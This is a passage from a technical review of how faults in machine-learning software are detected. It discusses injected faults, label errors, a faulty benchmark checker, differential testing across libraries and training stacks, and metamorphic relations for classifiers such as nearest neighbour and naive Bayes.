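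Jia, Zhong and colleagues, in *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*, planted faults only in lines that they knew the program would run. They used three implementations of a neural network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, built on the libraries Theano, TensorFlow and Keras. They made 1,832 faulty versions by altering the applications and the libraries. About 60% ran to the end without a visible error, and nearly all the rest crashed. The crash rate was about two fifths, almost the same as in Leotta and colleagues' runs that reached the altered line, although the two teams used different tools and learners.

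The faulty versions that finished tended to have lower accuracy and take longer to train, but in most of them the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The team trained each version with ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the 10,662 reviews into ten parts of about 1,066 and scores a model on each part in turn. At an accuracy of, say, 80%, chance alone gives the score on one part a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so a comparison of ten scores with ten others would usually miss a fault that lowers accuracy by half a point. Some of the faults with no significant effect may therefore have lowered accuracy slightly, but a programmer who relies on scores would miss them too.

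Jia and colleagues also caution researchers that "better results alone are insufficient to prove better parameters nor better treatments". If a fault can change a score about as much as a new method does, a small improvement reported in a paper may come from a fault.

Two other studies also suggest this. *Manifesting Bugs in Machine Learning Code* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2018) had already used planted faults to explore how errors in learning code become apparent. Xie and colleagues found that cross-validation alone does not detect faults in classification programs effectively enough, according to *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021).

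### Planted faults and real ones

The weak point of this evidence is that a tool planted the faults. Programmers misread formulas or forget that the last batch of data is smaller than the others, but they rarely swap a plus for a minus at random. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) questions how realistic planted faults in learning systems are, and whether mutation testing still has its classical meaning there. Jia and colleagues defend their choice by citing an early study in which real faults also produced 85% of the corrupted program states that planted faults caused. Some newer tools imitate real mistakes more closely. DeepCrime, for example, bases its planted faults on evidence about real ones, as *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) recounts, but its purpose is to assess test data.

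In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues avoided the difficulty by collecting real faults. They read 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, a programming interface many people use for TensorFlow, and found 77 faults that were reproducible, fixed and silent. Wrong calculations made up the largest group, at 30%. The team graded the faults by effect, from cosmetic display defects to completely different results, and concluded that most were serious enough to change the expected outcome of users' programs.

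That seems to contradict the studies with planted faults, in which most silent faults did little. Much of the difference comes from the samples, because a silent fault gets into a bug report only if a user notices it, and users notice the harmful ones. Jia and colleagues call this a survival bias and count it as a reason for planting faults. Planted faults include ones nobody would report but, unlike reported faults, they may be unrealistic. Neither kind of study can show how many faults are in the learners people use today.

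The Keras faults are better examples of how a score can go wrong. One was in the calculation of the score itself. Keras computed the average loss for each batch of data and then averaged the batches equally, even if the last one was smaller. With three rows in batches of two and one, and average losses of 10 and 9, it reported 9.5 instead of (2 × 10 + 1 × 9) / 3, or about 9.67. The fault did not affect training, but anyone who compared models by their reported validation loss was comparing slightly wrong numbers.

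In another case, a user trained a small model to 100% accuracy, saved it, reloaded it at once and measured 50%. A held-out score taken before the save would have been accurate for the original model but would have missed the fault, which a score taken after reloading would have shown. This supports the use of held-out scores, provided that testers take them from the model they will deploy.

A third fault would have improved the score. A user passed Keras a variable for the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and then set the variable to zero. The single weight should have stopped at about 0.9, but the change had no effect, and the weight kept falling to 0.005. The loss in this example was the square of the weight, so the best weight was zero, and the fault brought the program closer to it.

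### Wrong labels and faulty checkers

A held-out score compares predictions with labels, so it is only as reliable as the labels. Suppose a proportion η of the labels in a two-class test set, chosen at random, are wrong. A model with true accuracy *a* matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its expected score is *a*(1 − η) + (1 − *a*)η, or η + (1 − 2η)*a*. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and models with true accuracies of 94% and 91% have expected scores of 89.6% and 86.9%. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.7, but the better model still has the higher expected score.

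Label errors are rarely so random. In *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, Liem and Panichella (2020) looked for systematic problems in ImageNet, a collection of photographs long used to compare computer vision models. The version they studied gives each photograph one of 1,000 labels. They ran four well-known models on the 50,000 validation images. Each model had the official label among its five best guesses for more than 90% of the photographs, but for 2,269 images, or 4.5%, none of the four did.

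If the predictions of several good models all differ from a label, the label may be wrong. The models may instead share a weakness, which is quite possible here because all four were trained on the same images and came from only two families of network design. The 4.5% of images are therefore candidates for inspection, and the figure is not an estimate of the error rate. It is not an upper limit either, since models trained on faulty labels may reproduce them.

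Liem and Panichella also searched a dictionary database for labels that overlap in meaning. They found that "laptop" and "notebook" were treated as separate classes, as were "tub" and "bathtub". "Palace" and "castle" overlap too. A model whose first guess is "notebook" for a picture labelled "laptop" gets no credit for that guess. The search also returned "harp" and "harmonica" as synonyms, which suggests that a person still has to check the results. Other images contain several objects but have only one label. For a picture of a bucket of oranges, either "bucket" or "orange" would be reasonable, and the score depends on which one the labeller chose.

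With systematic errors like these, a model that has learned the labellers' habits can score higher than one that describes the pictures more accurately.

Many newer systems have no labels at all, and a program decides whether an answer was right. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, from October 2026, describes how this kind of check can fail badly in τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle requests from simulated customers of a shop or an airline. The agents are language models that act by calling software tools. At the end of a session, a checker compares the database with the state that a reference solution would have produced. To find that state, the checker resets the database and runs the reference solution on it, but it does not restore the agent's version afterwards.

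This does not affect the first score, because the checker records the agent's result before the reset. But the study's own evaluation software scored each session again after it ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the checker compared that solution with itself, and even an agent that only said goodbye would have passed the database check.

Replaying the recorded actions of 4,320 sessions on a clean database reduced the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each of the four agents lost between 24 and 34 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 98.0% to 64.4% and from first place to third, behind two versions of Qwen.

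Hoeffding's margin for 4,320 independent cases is 2.1 points, a small fraction of the error. The margin accounts only for chance in which cases were chosen, so it doesn't cover the checker's errors, which all went in the same direction. The 2.1-point margin is also too small, because the sessions repeated only 30 tasks. Treating each task's average as a single case gives a margin of 25 points.

Checkers are at least easier to test than learners, because testers can construct sessions whose correct verdict is known. For example, a checker must fail a session in which the agent does nothing and pass the reference solution. The study planted seven kinds of fault in checkers and ran eight checks of this kind. The checks exposed the fault in 54 of the 57 combinations of fault and checker where it made a demonstrable difference. They did not reveal that the original checker accepts a required number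 even when it appears inside a longer one, so an agent that answered 1,000 could pass when the right answer was 100.

### One model or many data sets

If the labels are right, the scoring code works and the test set is large, a good score shows that one model's error rate on one population is about as low as the score suggests. A botanist who wants to identify two species in one region needs little more than that, even if the learning program contains mistakes.

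The maintainers of a learning library, by contrast, want their program to work on data sets they will never see, and it returns a new model for each one. To apply the statistics of held-out scores to the learner, they would have to count data sets instead of rows. If a fault does harm on one data set in ten, nine randomly chosen data sets have a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of missing it. If it does harm on one in a hundred, that chance rises to 91%, and the maintainers would need about 300 data sets for a 95% chance of including one that it harms.

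The maintainers could not really draw data sets at random, because nobody has a list of all the data on which people will run the program. Leotta and colleagues chose three real data sets that were free and small enough to limit computing time. That is sensible for an experiment, and it is probably a common way to choose test data. Even if the maintainers found a data set on which the fault does harm, they would still have to recognise the harm. A program that loses 38 points on the body-mass data still returns a score, and someone who had never seen a correct program's result might attribute the low score to a hard problem.

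## The view that a second implementation can serve as the check

A low score on the body-mass data would look suspicious if another program running the same algorithm on the same data scored 38 points higher. The second program would serve as a pseudo-oracle, as the C version of MartiRank did when it exposed the missing-value fault in the original. Engineers now call this differential testing. They run several implementations on the same input and treat disagreement as a sign of a fault.

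### Comparing two classifiers

Suppose a second programmer writes another 3-nearest-neighbour classifier for the botanist without seeing the first one. Both programmers work from one specification, which sets K, the distance and the rule for ties. The tester gives both programs the same training rows and query, and compares the predicted species. If the predictions differ, either one of the programs is wrong or the two don't follow the same specification after all, and somebody has to find out which.

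The original six plants don't expose the fault, because the program that skips the last row agrees with a correct one on every leaf length. But a tester with two programs doesn't need to work out expected answers or guess what the fault might be, so a computer can generate the data. Suppose it keeps the six leaf lengths and assigns the species at random. For a query of 8 centimetres, the correct program uses the plants at 6, 7 and 8, and the faulty one uses those at 3, 6 and 7. Their answers differ when the plants at 6 and 7 have different labels and the plants at 3 and 8 do too. That is true of 16 of the 64 possible labellings, so each random labelling has a one in four chance of exposing the fault, and ten together have a 94% chance.

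Much of the work is making the comparison fair. Alebiosu and colleagues distinguish explicit settings, such as K, from implicit settings, which are built into the code. One implicit setting is normalisation, which rescales the features before the program computes distances. Some programs divide each feature by its range and others by its standard deviation. Both methods leave the order of the neighbours unchanged when leaf length is the only feature, but with length and width they can pick different neighbours even if neither program contains a mistake. The team therefore compared only programs with the same implicit settings, and set each explicit setting to the same value in all of them. Default values can differ widely. One of their nearest-neighbour programs had a default K of 90, and its labels at that value matched its labels at K = 1 for only 56.7% of the queries.

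Weyuker warned that the method is expensive because it requires writing at least two programs, and a third if a computer is to compare the outputs. Davis and Weyuker suggested writing the pseudo-oracle in a very high-level language, which is quicker to write in. The program can run slowly because it is used only for checking. Tom Gilb, a software consultant who in the 1970s promoted writing programs twice, thought the benefits justified the extra cost. The second program need not double a project's budget, because both versions share a specification and test data. For a popular algorithm, other people have usually written several versions already.

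### Letting the majority decide

Comparing two programs can reveal a disagreement but not which program is wrong. With more programs, a tester can take a majority vote. Alebiosu and colleagues count a label as the expected output if at least half of the programs return it. If two labels tie, or no label reaches half, the result is undecided.

Suppose six programs classify a query, and the tester uses majority voting to decide which to inspect. If four return one label and two return the other, the tester inspects the two in the minority. If the split is three to three, the tester inspects none, although at least three must be wrong if the specification allows only one answer. A pairwise comparison would report that disagreement, but would not identify which programs to suspect.

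The vote can be much more reliable than the individual programs. If each of three programs gets a two-class query wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. However, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in a 1986 experiment that separately written programs did not fail independently.

In October 2016, Alebiosu and colleagues reported the first trial of voting on learners. They collected 30 implementations of nearest neighbour and 30 of naive Bayes, a classifier that estimates how common each feature value is within each class and combines the estimates as if the features were independent. Half of the 60 programs could not run on the team's data without substantial code changes. The remaining 20 nearest-neighbour and 10 naive Bayes programs ranged from student projects to the widely used packages Weka, RapidMiner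 and KNIME. The published results are for Iris, a classic data set of flower measurements.

Fourteen of the 30 programs disagreed with the majority at least once. The team traced these disagreements to nine previously unknown faults, four in the nearest-neighbour programs and five in the naive Bayes ones. The nearest-neighbour tests all used K = 1, so they could not have revealed a fault in the step where several neighbours vote on the label.

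The majority label matched the true species for 29 of 30 flowers with nearest neighbour and 28 of 30 with naive Bayes. The team treats this as evidence that the vote is a good substitute for the algorithm-expected output. But their own argument implies that true labels are the wrong standard, because a faultless classifier gets some of them wrong.

In their most interesting test, the team removed every fault-free program and let only the faulty ones vote. The faulty nearest-neighbour programs still got 29 of the 30 flowers right (96.67%), because their failures rarely fell on the same flower. With naive Bayes, accuracy fell from 93.33% to 76.67%, or from 28 flowers to 23. Only four programs were left, and three of them gave wrong predictions. (The report counts seven of the nearest-neighbour programs as faulty, though its list of faults names only three.)

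The team concludes that voting becomes more effective as the number of programs grows, even if they are all faulty. Their result supports only the narrower claim that a vote can still give the correct output when the programs' faults show up on different inputs. If twenty programs copied the same error from a tutorial, they would outvote a correct program on every input where that error affects the output.

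These figures all come from the 2016 report. The version that Alebiosu and colleagues presented at an AAAI conference workshop in February 2018, with Srisakaokul as first author, gives different figures. It reports 13 faults and one possible fault in 19 nearest-neighbour programs, and 16 faults in 7 naive Bayes programs. Seven of the faults, and the possible one, were in Weka, RapidMiner and KNIME, where the 2016 tests had found nothing. So the first round of tests probably missed a good deal, and neither count is an estimate of how many faults such programs contain.

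Herbold and Tunkel (2022) later compared classifiers from four toolkits, but most work on differential testing has moved to neural networks.

### One trained model on several libraries

Keras once let programmers choose which lower-level library, or backend, would do a network's calculations. The same network could run on Google's TensorFlow, Microsoft's CNTK or Theano, which gave Keras users three implementations to compare. In *CRADLE*, Pham, Lutellier and colleagues (2019) took 30 networks that other people had trained and ran each on the available backends. A trained network has fixed weights, so every backend should make the same predictions. The team did not compare training, because its random choices make runs differ even on the same backend.

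Even correct backends don't return identical numbers. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of the operations affects the answer. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Theano and CNTK always differed slightly for this reason, by up to about 0.00001.

Pham and colleagues compared how highly each backend ranked an image's true label to pick out the differences worth investigating. A label in place *r* of the top five gets 2^(5 − *r*) points, so first place is worth 16 and fifth place 1, and a label outside the top five gets none. The distance between two backends is the difference in points, and the team set a threshold of 8. For a photograph of a petri dish, TensorFlow ranked the right label first, while CNTK ranked "analog clock" first and did not include "petri dish" in its top five, so the distance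 was 16.

The cause was a misplaced bracket. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network by subtracting their mean and dividing by roughly their standard deviation. The correct formula is

(*x* − mean) / √(variance + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The code for CNTK computed (*x* − mean) / (√variance + ε) instead. If ε is 0.001 and the variance is 1, the two results differ by about 0.05%. If the variance is 0.0001, the correct divisor is about 0.033 and the faulty one is 0.011, so the faulty result is three times too large. Whether anybody notices depends on the network and the image.

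This fault could leave a held-out score unchanged. One affected network, a dog classifier, had an accuracy of 29.9% on both TensorFlow and CNTK, although the two backends ranked the labels of individual photographs differently. Another fault, in how TensorFlow's backend padded the edges of images, once produced a right answer by accident. The faulty backend recognised a picture of bananas, while the correct one returned "tennis ball", which was the algorithm-expected output.

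Pham and colleagues found 104 distinct patterns of inconsistency and traced them to seven faults. Another five faults caused crashes. Keras's own tests had caught none of the twelve. To find the source of an inconsistency, the team measured how far apart the backends were after each layer and looked for the layer where the gap suddenly grew. Narrowing the search this way matters in practice because a single run could involve 781 calls to backend functions. For four of the seven faults, the first layer the method highlighted was the one developers repaired.

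A person then read the code to decide which backend was wrong, which took an hour or two per fault. This reasonably answers the objection that comparing two programs can't show which one is wrong when they disagree. A vote among more programs only makes it quicker to guess where to look.

### Matching functions across seven libraries

Running whole networks tests only the functions those networks use. Duan, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead compared individual functions across seven libraries in *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing*. Their tool first has to work out which functions correspond, such as PyTorch's `clamp` and TensorFlow's `clip_by_value`.

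Of 20,202 pairs of functions, the tool had no way to call 7,163 on a common input. Another 184 pairs ran successfully but gave different results on an ordinary input. The team examined all 184 and found nothing it could count as a fault. The differences came from functions that didn't really correspond, settings with different meanings and harmless rounding, so disagreement alone was not proof of a fault.

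The tool then randomly altered the inputs of the remaining functions, favouring changes that increased the difference between the outputs, and included awkward values such as infinity. It found 72 discrepancies. In one, TensorFlow's inverse error function returned infinity for the largest 32-bit number below 1, where the right answer is about 3.83. By the time of the paper, developers had confirmed 25 discrepancies and had yet to decide on 41 reports. Duan and colleagues checked the discrepancies against documentation and, where they could, against established numerical software, because a difference alone doesn't show which library is wrong.

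An easier comparison uses one library and runs the same function on an ordinary processor (CPU) and on a graphics processor (GPU). The team replayed 50 of its discrepancies this way, and none produced a difference. All 50 came from a search across libraries, which put the single-library method at a disadvantage, but the result does show that one library can return the same wrong answer on both kinds of hardware.

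Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*. They used a language model to turn old bug reports into tests for similar functions, and found 31 silent faults in PyTorch. Comparing CPU and GPU outputs would have missed 96% of them. They also sorted silent library faults into nine categories and concluded that eight have no general oracle, meaning no ready-made check that works for every function. The exception is wrong gradients, which a tester can detect by comparing the computed gradient with a numerical estimate of the slope.

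Comparison provides a partial check for three of the eight, the differences between CPU and GPU and between two pairs of execution modes. It can reveal numerical discrepancies there but not other unintended behaviour. The other five include wrong outputs, slow performance and models that change when a user saves and reloads them. A second library can help with a wrong output if it has a matching function, but somebody has to establish that the functions match and decide what counts as the same result, and that work differs from function to function.

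Language models may make it easier to match library functions with counterparts. *Enhancing Differential Testing With LLMs For Testing Deep Learning Libraries* describes DLLens, a tool that uses a language model to find or assemble these counterparts and adds checks for any the model gets wrong. DLLens produced counterparts for 1.84 times as many functions as earlier techniques did.

### Comparing training with training

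Checking that a trained network gives the same predictions on three backends does not test the program that trained it. *Muffin* (2022) instead generates networks at random and compares libraries during training, at each stage of a training step: computing the predictions, computing the loss, and working backwards to the gradients, which determine how the weights should change.

In *D3*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of running one library. Large networks don't fit on a single processor, so engineers split the work among many, in what they call distributed training. The split should affect only speed and memory use, so the team required a network trained on several processors to give nearly the same outputs as one trained on a single processor with the same data. Two outputs *a* and *b* could differ by at most 0.0005 + 0.0001 × |*b*|.

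One fault they found had been costing a multinational company money. Each processor computes the average gradient for its share of the data, and the program should then average the results. The company's program added them instead. If two processors both get a gradient of 3, the combined gradient should be 3, but the program used 6. The error grows with the number of processors. The company first trained its models on, say, 128 GPUs and later updated them on 64, which halved the gradients and made the models less accurate. A short test on one machine would barely have shown the fault, because accuracy suffered little until training had run for a long time.

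The team generated 400 networks for PyTorch and 400 for TensorFlow, and trained them under 101 distributed settings. The 16,073 inconsistencies came from just 14 faults, and seven other faults caused crashes. Twelve of the 21 faults were new. Eleven appeared only after at least one training step, so a test like CRADLE's, which used only already trained networks, could not have found them.

Some of these count as faults only because of the rule. Several involve batch normalisation, where each processor used the mean and variance of its own share of the data. PyTorch's developers responded by adding a separate, synchronised version of the function. A programmer who expects the ordinary version to use each processor's own data could say it works as designed.

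The comparison also misses errors in the library that both runs share. If PyTorch computed a loss wrongly in both modes, the outputs would still agree. Later tools have the same limit but handle larger models. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) checks distributed training programs for silent faults. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) used proof instead of test runs to verify that the distributed training plans for Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3 671B are equivalent to the undivided ones. *It Takes Two to Entangle* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that one can reconstruct the ordinary model's outputs from the distributed model's.

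### Two stacks for one language model

In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (August 2026), Tran and Dang compared two complete training stacks, meaning all the software between the raw text and the finished model. They further trained Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 596 million weights, on 168,574 medical examination questions with written explanations. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set added beside them, here about 10 million. One stack was PyTorch with its usual companion libraries. The other was numbat, a framework they had written in the programming language Zig. A single configuration file fixed every setting whose default might differ between the stacks.

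Tran and Dang argue that counting implementations is misleading, because programs can be independent in different respects:

- *Stack independence*: PyTorch and numbat share no code, so a common arithmetic mistake is unlikely.
- *Orchestration independence*: separately written training loops, in Python and in Zig, call numbat's arithmetic. They test the loops and the interface but not the arithmetic.
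- *Runtime independence*: programs in six languages call the same arithmetic. They differ in how they manage memory and share work between threads.

They checked agreement at four levels, so that a failure at a lower level could explain one further up:

| Level | What the stacks have to agree on |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Results of single operations, and the held-out loss before training |
| Model loading | Every weight, after loading the released model |
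| Data rendering | The exact sequence of tokens (pieces of text) made from each record |
| Trajectory | The held-out loss at 42 points during training, and the size of the gradients |

Before training, both stacks reported a held-out loss of 3.672389. Over the 10,536 updates that followed, their losses differed by 0.134% on average and never by more than 0.316%. Neither stack's loss was consistently higher. The median size of the gradients also agreed to within 0.1%, which is further evidence that the stacks match, because two different models can have the same loss.

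The comparison found 17 faults during development, five of which caused outright failures. Two were arithmetic mistakes of the kind that differential testing is usually used to find, and correcting them changed the held-out loss by 0.0003. The most harmful fault was in the preparation of the text, though training had looked healthy throughout. In Qwen3's conversation layout, the final answer begins with an empty section for reasoning, but the program had used a generic layout. Correcting this changed the loss by 0.15, about 500 times as much. Since the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next token, an extra 0.15 means that the typical probability is 14% lower.

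A tool that compares library functions would not have found this fault, because the layout code belongs to the project, not the library. Tran and Dang rightly add that the factor of 500 is a single observation.

Tran and Dang attribute four more faults to runtime independence. Go, for example, can move a task from one thread to another in the middle of a calculation. Numbat kept some of its settings separately for each thread, so a calculation could start with gradients switched on and continue with them switched off. Tran and Dang write that only a language with a different way of managing memory could expose these four faults, but their own table lists the trajectory comparison as also exposing one of them.

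That table is the weakest part of the study. It records which check exposed each fault, but Tran and Dang reconstructed it afterwards from their development notes, and it lists no check for seven of the 17 faults. To measure which faults each check can catch, they would have to put the faults back one at a time and run every check, which they name as the most valuable next step.

They also used only one seed. Without repeated runs of the same stack, nobody knows how much difference between two correct runs is normal, so calling 0.134% small is a judgement. At a loss of around 2.3, that difference is about 0.003, ten times the effect of the two arithmetic faults, which the held-out loss alone would probably not have revealed. The numbat run was also interrupted near the end and resumed without part of the optimiser's saved state.

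Finally, Tran and Dang wrote the second stack, and the faults they describe in detail were all in numbat or in programs built on it. The study is good evidence that a mature framework can expose mistakes in a new one, but much weaker evidence that a new framework would expose mistakes in PyTorch.

In a separate timing test, an update took 4.6 seconds with PyTorch and 4.1 with numbat, so running the second stack took about as long as running the first. The test did not measure the work of writing the second program, which was Weyuker's concern, and doubling the computation is a bigger problem for a model that takes months to train. However, two of the checks need no second training run. Comparing the untrained model's loss takes minutes, and comparing the prepared text for a few records would have exposed the layout fault before training began.

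## The view that relations between runs can be checked instead

Writing a second program takes time, and for many learners nobody has done it. A tester with only one program can still run it twice, on inputs whose correct outputs must be related in a known way, and compare the results. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

### One program and two inputs

For any angle, sin(π − *x*) = sin *x*, so sin 42° and sin 138° are equal. Suppose a program computes sines by adding the first four terms of a standard series, *x* − *x*³/3! + *x*⁵/5! − *x*⁷/7!, with *x* in radians. For 42° it returns 0.6691, which is correct to four decimal places. For 138° it returns 0.6620. Because the results differ, at least one must be wrong, and a tester can tell this without knowing the sine of either angle.

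In this test, 42° is the source input, and 138° is the follow-up input, which the tester derives from it. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output must change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. To test a program *f*, the tester runs it on a source input *x*, applies a transformation *t* to *x*, runs the program on *t*(*x*), and checks whether *f*(*x*) and *f*(*t*(*x*)) satisfy the relation.

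Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed the method in *Metamorphic Testing* as a use for tests that had found no faults, which testers usually put aside. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path through a network, which nobody can easily check on a large network. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal the shortest distance from *y* to *x*. Another example is a program that solves a system of linear equations. Swapping two of the equations leaves the solution unchanged, but it may make the program carry out different steps, and a fault in those steps can show up as a different solution. Swapping two rows of training data is much the same idea.

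Passing such a test proves little, so a relation is only a partial oracle. A program that returned half the correct sine for every angle would still satisfy sin(π − *x*) = sin *x*. *Using Metamorphic Testing at Runtime to Detect Defects in Applications* (Murphy, 2008) notes that both outputs can be wrong even when they are related as expected.

Checking relations between runs is especially useful for learners because it works on any data. For example, a tester who didn't know the right ranking of the company's devices could still have shuffled the company's data and checked that the ranking stayed the same. Murphy proposed running such checks in the background while people use the program, so that their real data become the source inputs.

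### Six kinds of relation

In *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (2008), Murphy, Kaiser, Hu and Wu classified the relations that learners satisfy into six kinds. Murphy and Kaiser summarise these in *Metamorphic Runtime Checking of Non-Testable Programs* and illustrate them with a program that adds up numbers. For example, if each of *n* numbers grows by *c*, the sum must grow by *nc*.

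All six kinds apply to the botanist's classifier. The source input is the original table of six plants and a new leaf of 4.8 centimetres. Both the correct program and the one that skips the last row output B for this input. A correct program must still output B after each of the following changes.

| Kind | Change to the input | Answer of the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Add 1 centimetre to every length, including the new leaf | B |
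| Multiplicative | Convert every length to millimetres | B |
| Permutative | Reorder the rows as 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 6 | A |
| Invertive | List the rows in reverse order | B |
| Inclusive | Add the new plant to the training data with the label B | B |
| Exclusive | Remove the plant with 1-centimetre leaves | B |

The reordering exposes the fault. The plant at 6 centimetres is now in the last row, so the faulty program never reads it. The three nearest remaining plants are at 3, 7 and 2 centimetres, with labels A, B and A, so the program outputs A. The correct program still uses 6, 3 and 7 and outputs B. No query on the original training set could have exposed this fault, because the two programs agreed on every leaf length.

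The tester can shuffle the rows at random instead of guessing which order will expose the fault. For a leaf of 4.8 centimetres, the answer changes whenever the plant at 6 or the plant at 7 centimetres ends up last. This happens in one shuffle out of three on average, so ten shuffles have a 98% chance of exposing the fault. Reversing the rows doesn't help, because it puts the plant at 1 centimetre last, and leaving that plant out doesn't change any answer.

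Whether a test exposes a fault depends on the source input as much as on the relation. Skipping any one of the six plants either leaves the boundary between A and B at 4.5 centimetres or moves it to 4 or 5. A leaf of 2.4 centimetres is below all three values, so no shuffle could have exposed the fault with that leaf as the input.

Some faulty programs satisfy all six relations in the table. If the programmer set K to 1 instead of 3, the botanist would have a correct 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, whose output also doesn't depend on the order of the rows or the unit of length. The program would correctly carry out the wrong algorithm, much like the program that returns half the sine.

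### Relations that a correct program may violate

Even reordering the rows can change a correct program's output when a tie decides it. For a leaf of exactly 4.5 centimetres, two rows tie and the program chooses the earlier one. It therefore outputs A with the rows in their original order and B with the rows reversed, and this difference is not a fault.

Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010), in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, separate necessary relations, which follow from the algorithm, from relations that a user would merely expect. Code that breaks a necessary relation is faulty, but a broken expected relation may only show that the algorithm behaves in a way that surprises people, which is still useful to know when choosing an algorithm.

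They listed eleven relations for classifiers and found that six are necessary for nearest neighbour, whatever the value of K. For example, if the tester adds the query to the training data with its predicted label, the program must predict that label again, because the label gains a neighbour at distance zero.

Removing a class that the program did not predict can change the prediction. Suppose there are three species, the nearest three plants belong to A, B and C, and the program breaks the tie in favour of A. If the tester deletes all plants of species C and the next-nearest plant is a B, then B wins by two votes to one. When K is 1, the prediction must stay the same because the nearest plant is still the nearest, so Xie and colleagues used K = 1 for this relation and for the four others that had failed.

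This classification is easy to get wrong. Xie and colleagues count rescaling any subset of the features as a necessary relation, but their proof for nearest neighbour covers only the case where all features are rescaled by the same factor. If the botanist recorded both length and width and converted only the widths to millimetres, differences in width would count for ten times as much in the distance, and a correct program could choose different neighbours. The relation holds for a subset only if the program normalises the features first. A tester has to know such details before calling a violation a fault.

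Other relations are based only on what testers expect. Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, criticise a 2017 study by Ding, Kang and Hu whose first relation was that a deep network should be more accurate than a support vector machine. No algorithm guarantees this, so a violation would not be evidence of a bug in the code.

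### Faults in Weka

Xie and colleagues applied their relations to the nearest-neighbour and naive Bayes programs in Weka, using random training data with four features and three labels. The nearest-neighbour program satisfied all the necessary relations but violated four of the others, mostly because of how it broke ties. The naive Bayes program violated four relations that the team considered necessary.

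One cause was rounding. Weka's naive Bayes program computes the average gap between a feature's distinct values and rounds every value to a multiple of that gap. In the team's example, the training values are 2, 5, 7, 7 and 10, so the gap is 8/3, or about 2.67. Suppose a new case has the value 3.5, which rounds to 2.67. If the tester adds 1 to every value, the training values round to the same multiples as before, but the new case becomes 4.5, which rounds to 5.33. The new case has then moved relative to the training data, so its predicted label may change.

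Another cause was that Weka adds one to the count of every class when it estimates how common each class is. In a training set with eight rows and six possible labels, a label that never occurs therefore gets a probability of 1/14 instead of zero. Xie and colleagues list this among the defects and suggest making it optional. But statisticians add one to counts so that a class missing from a small sample doesn't get a probability of zero. If Weka's developers meant to use this estimate, the program followed its specification and didn't have to satisfy the relation. The rounding is a more convincing fault, because a prediction shouldn't depend on where the scale starts.

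To measure how many faults the relations catch, the team planted 30 faults in each program using a tool that makes small random changes to the code. They set aside the versions that did not compile or crashed. With 300 random source inputs, the relations caught 19 of the remaining 24 faults in nearest neighbour and 20 of 26 in naive Bayes. Seven of the missed faults could not have affected these tests. Excluding those, the relations caught about 90% of the faults in each program.

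Swapping the names of the classes and removing a class each caught 15 of the nearest-neighbour faults, while rescaling the features caught none. In naive Bayes, rescaling caught 18 faults, the most of any relation. A tester who chose a relation because it had worked well on another algorithm could easily choose the wrong one.

The team also ran the faulty programs through ten-fold cross-validation on simulated data with five clearly separated classes. The correct nearest-neighbour program and one of the faulty ones both got 0.06% of the cases wrong. Removing a class exposed that fault in 4.67% of the tests. Of the 39 faults that the relations caught, 13 left the error rate below 2%.

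In one of these 13, `+=` had become `=` in the line that adds up the squared differences between two rows, so only the last feature counted towards the distance. The error rate was only 1.55%, because one feature was nearly enough to tell the classes apart. But if the tester adds a last feature with the same value in every row, all distances become zero, and the program chooses its neighbours arbitrarily. Adding an uninformative feature exposed this fault in 27% of the tests.

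These figures are good evidence that relations find faults that scores miss. They cannot show which method finds more, because the published comparison includes only faults that the relations caught. It would leave out any fault that lowered the score but satisfied every relation.

### Why a later study caught far fewer

In *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, Saha and Kanewala (2019) repeated the experiment on the same version of Weka's nearest-neighbour program, with the same eleven relations but many more planted faults. The relations caught 105 of the 709 faults, or 14.8%, compared with 79% in the earlier study.

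The two teams must have been measuring different things, because chance in a small sample cannot explain the gap. If 24 faults are a random sample and a tester catches 19 of them, the true detection rate is very likely between 58% and 93%.

Saha and Kanewala blame the choice of faults. Xie and colleagues used a limited set of code changes, which may not have represented the possible faults well. They also planted faults in some of Weka's general-purpose files, where Saha and Kanewala planted none.

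The number of source inputs probably matters too. Xie and colleagues needed the 300 they used, because on average only 3.65% of their input pairs exposed a given nearest-neighbour fault. Saha and Kanewala used ten source inputs for each relation in their smaller comparisons. If a relation exposes a fault in 2% of pairs, 300 inputs will almost certainly reveal it, but ten have only an 18% chance of doing so.

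The third difference is in what counts as a miss. Saha and Kanewala's 709 faults were all in lines that the tests executed, and the team tried to exclude changes that make no difference to the program. That is hard with hundreds of faults, so some harmless changes, like those in Leotta and colleagues' study, probably remained. The 14.8% therefore probably underestimates the share of harmful faults that the relations catch.

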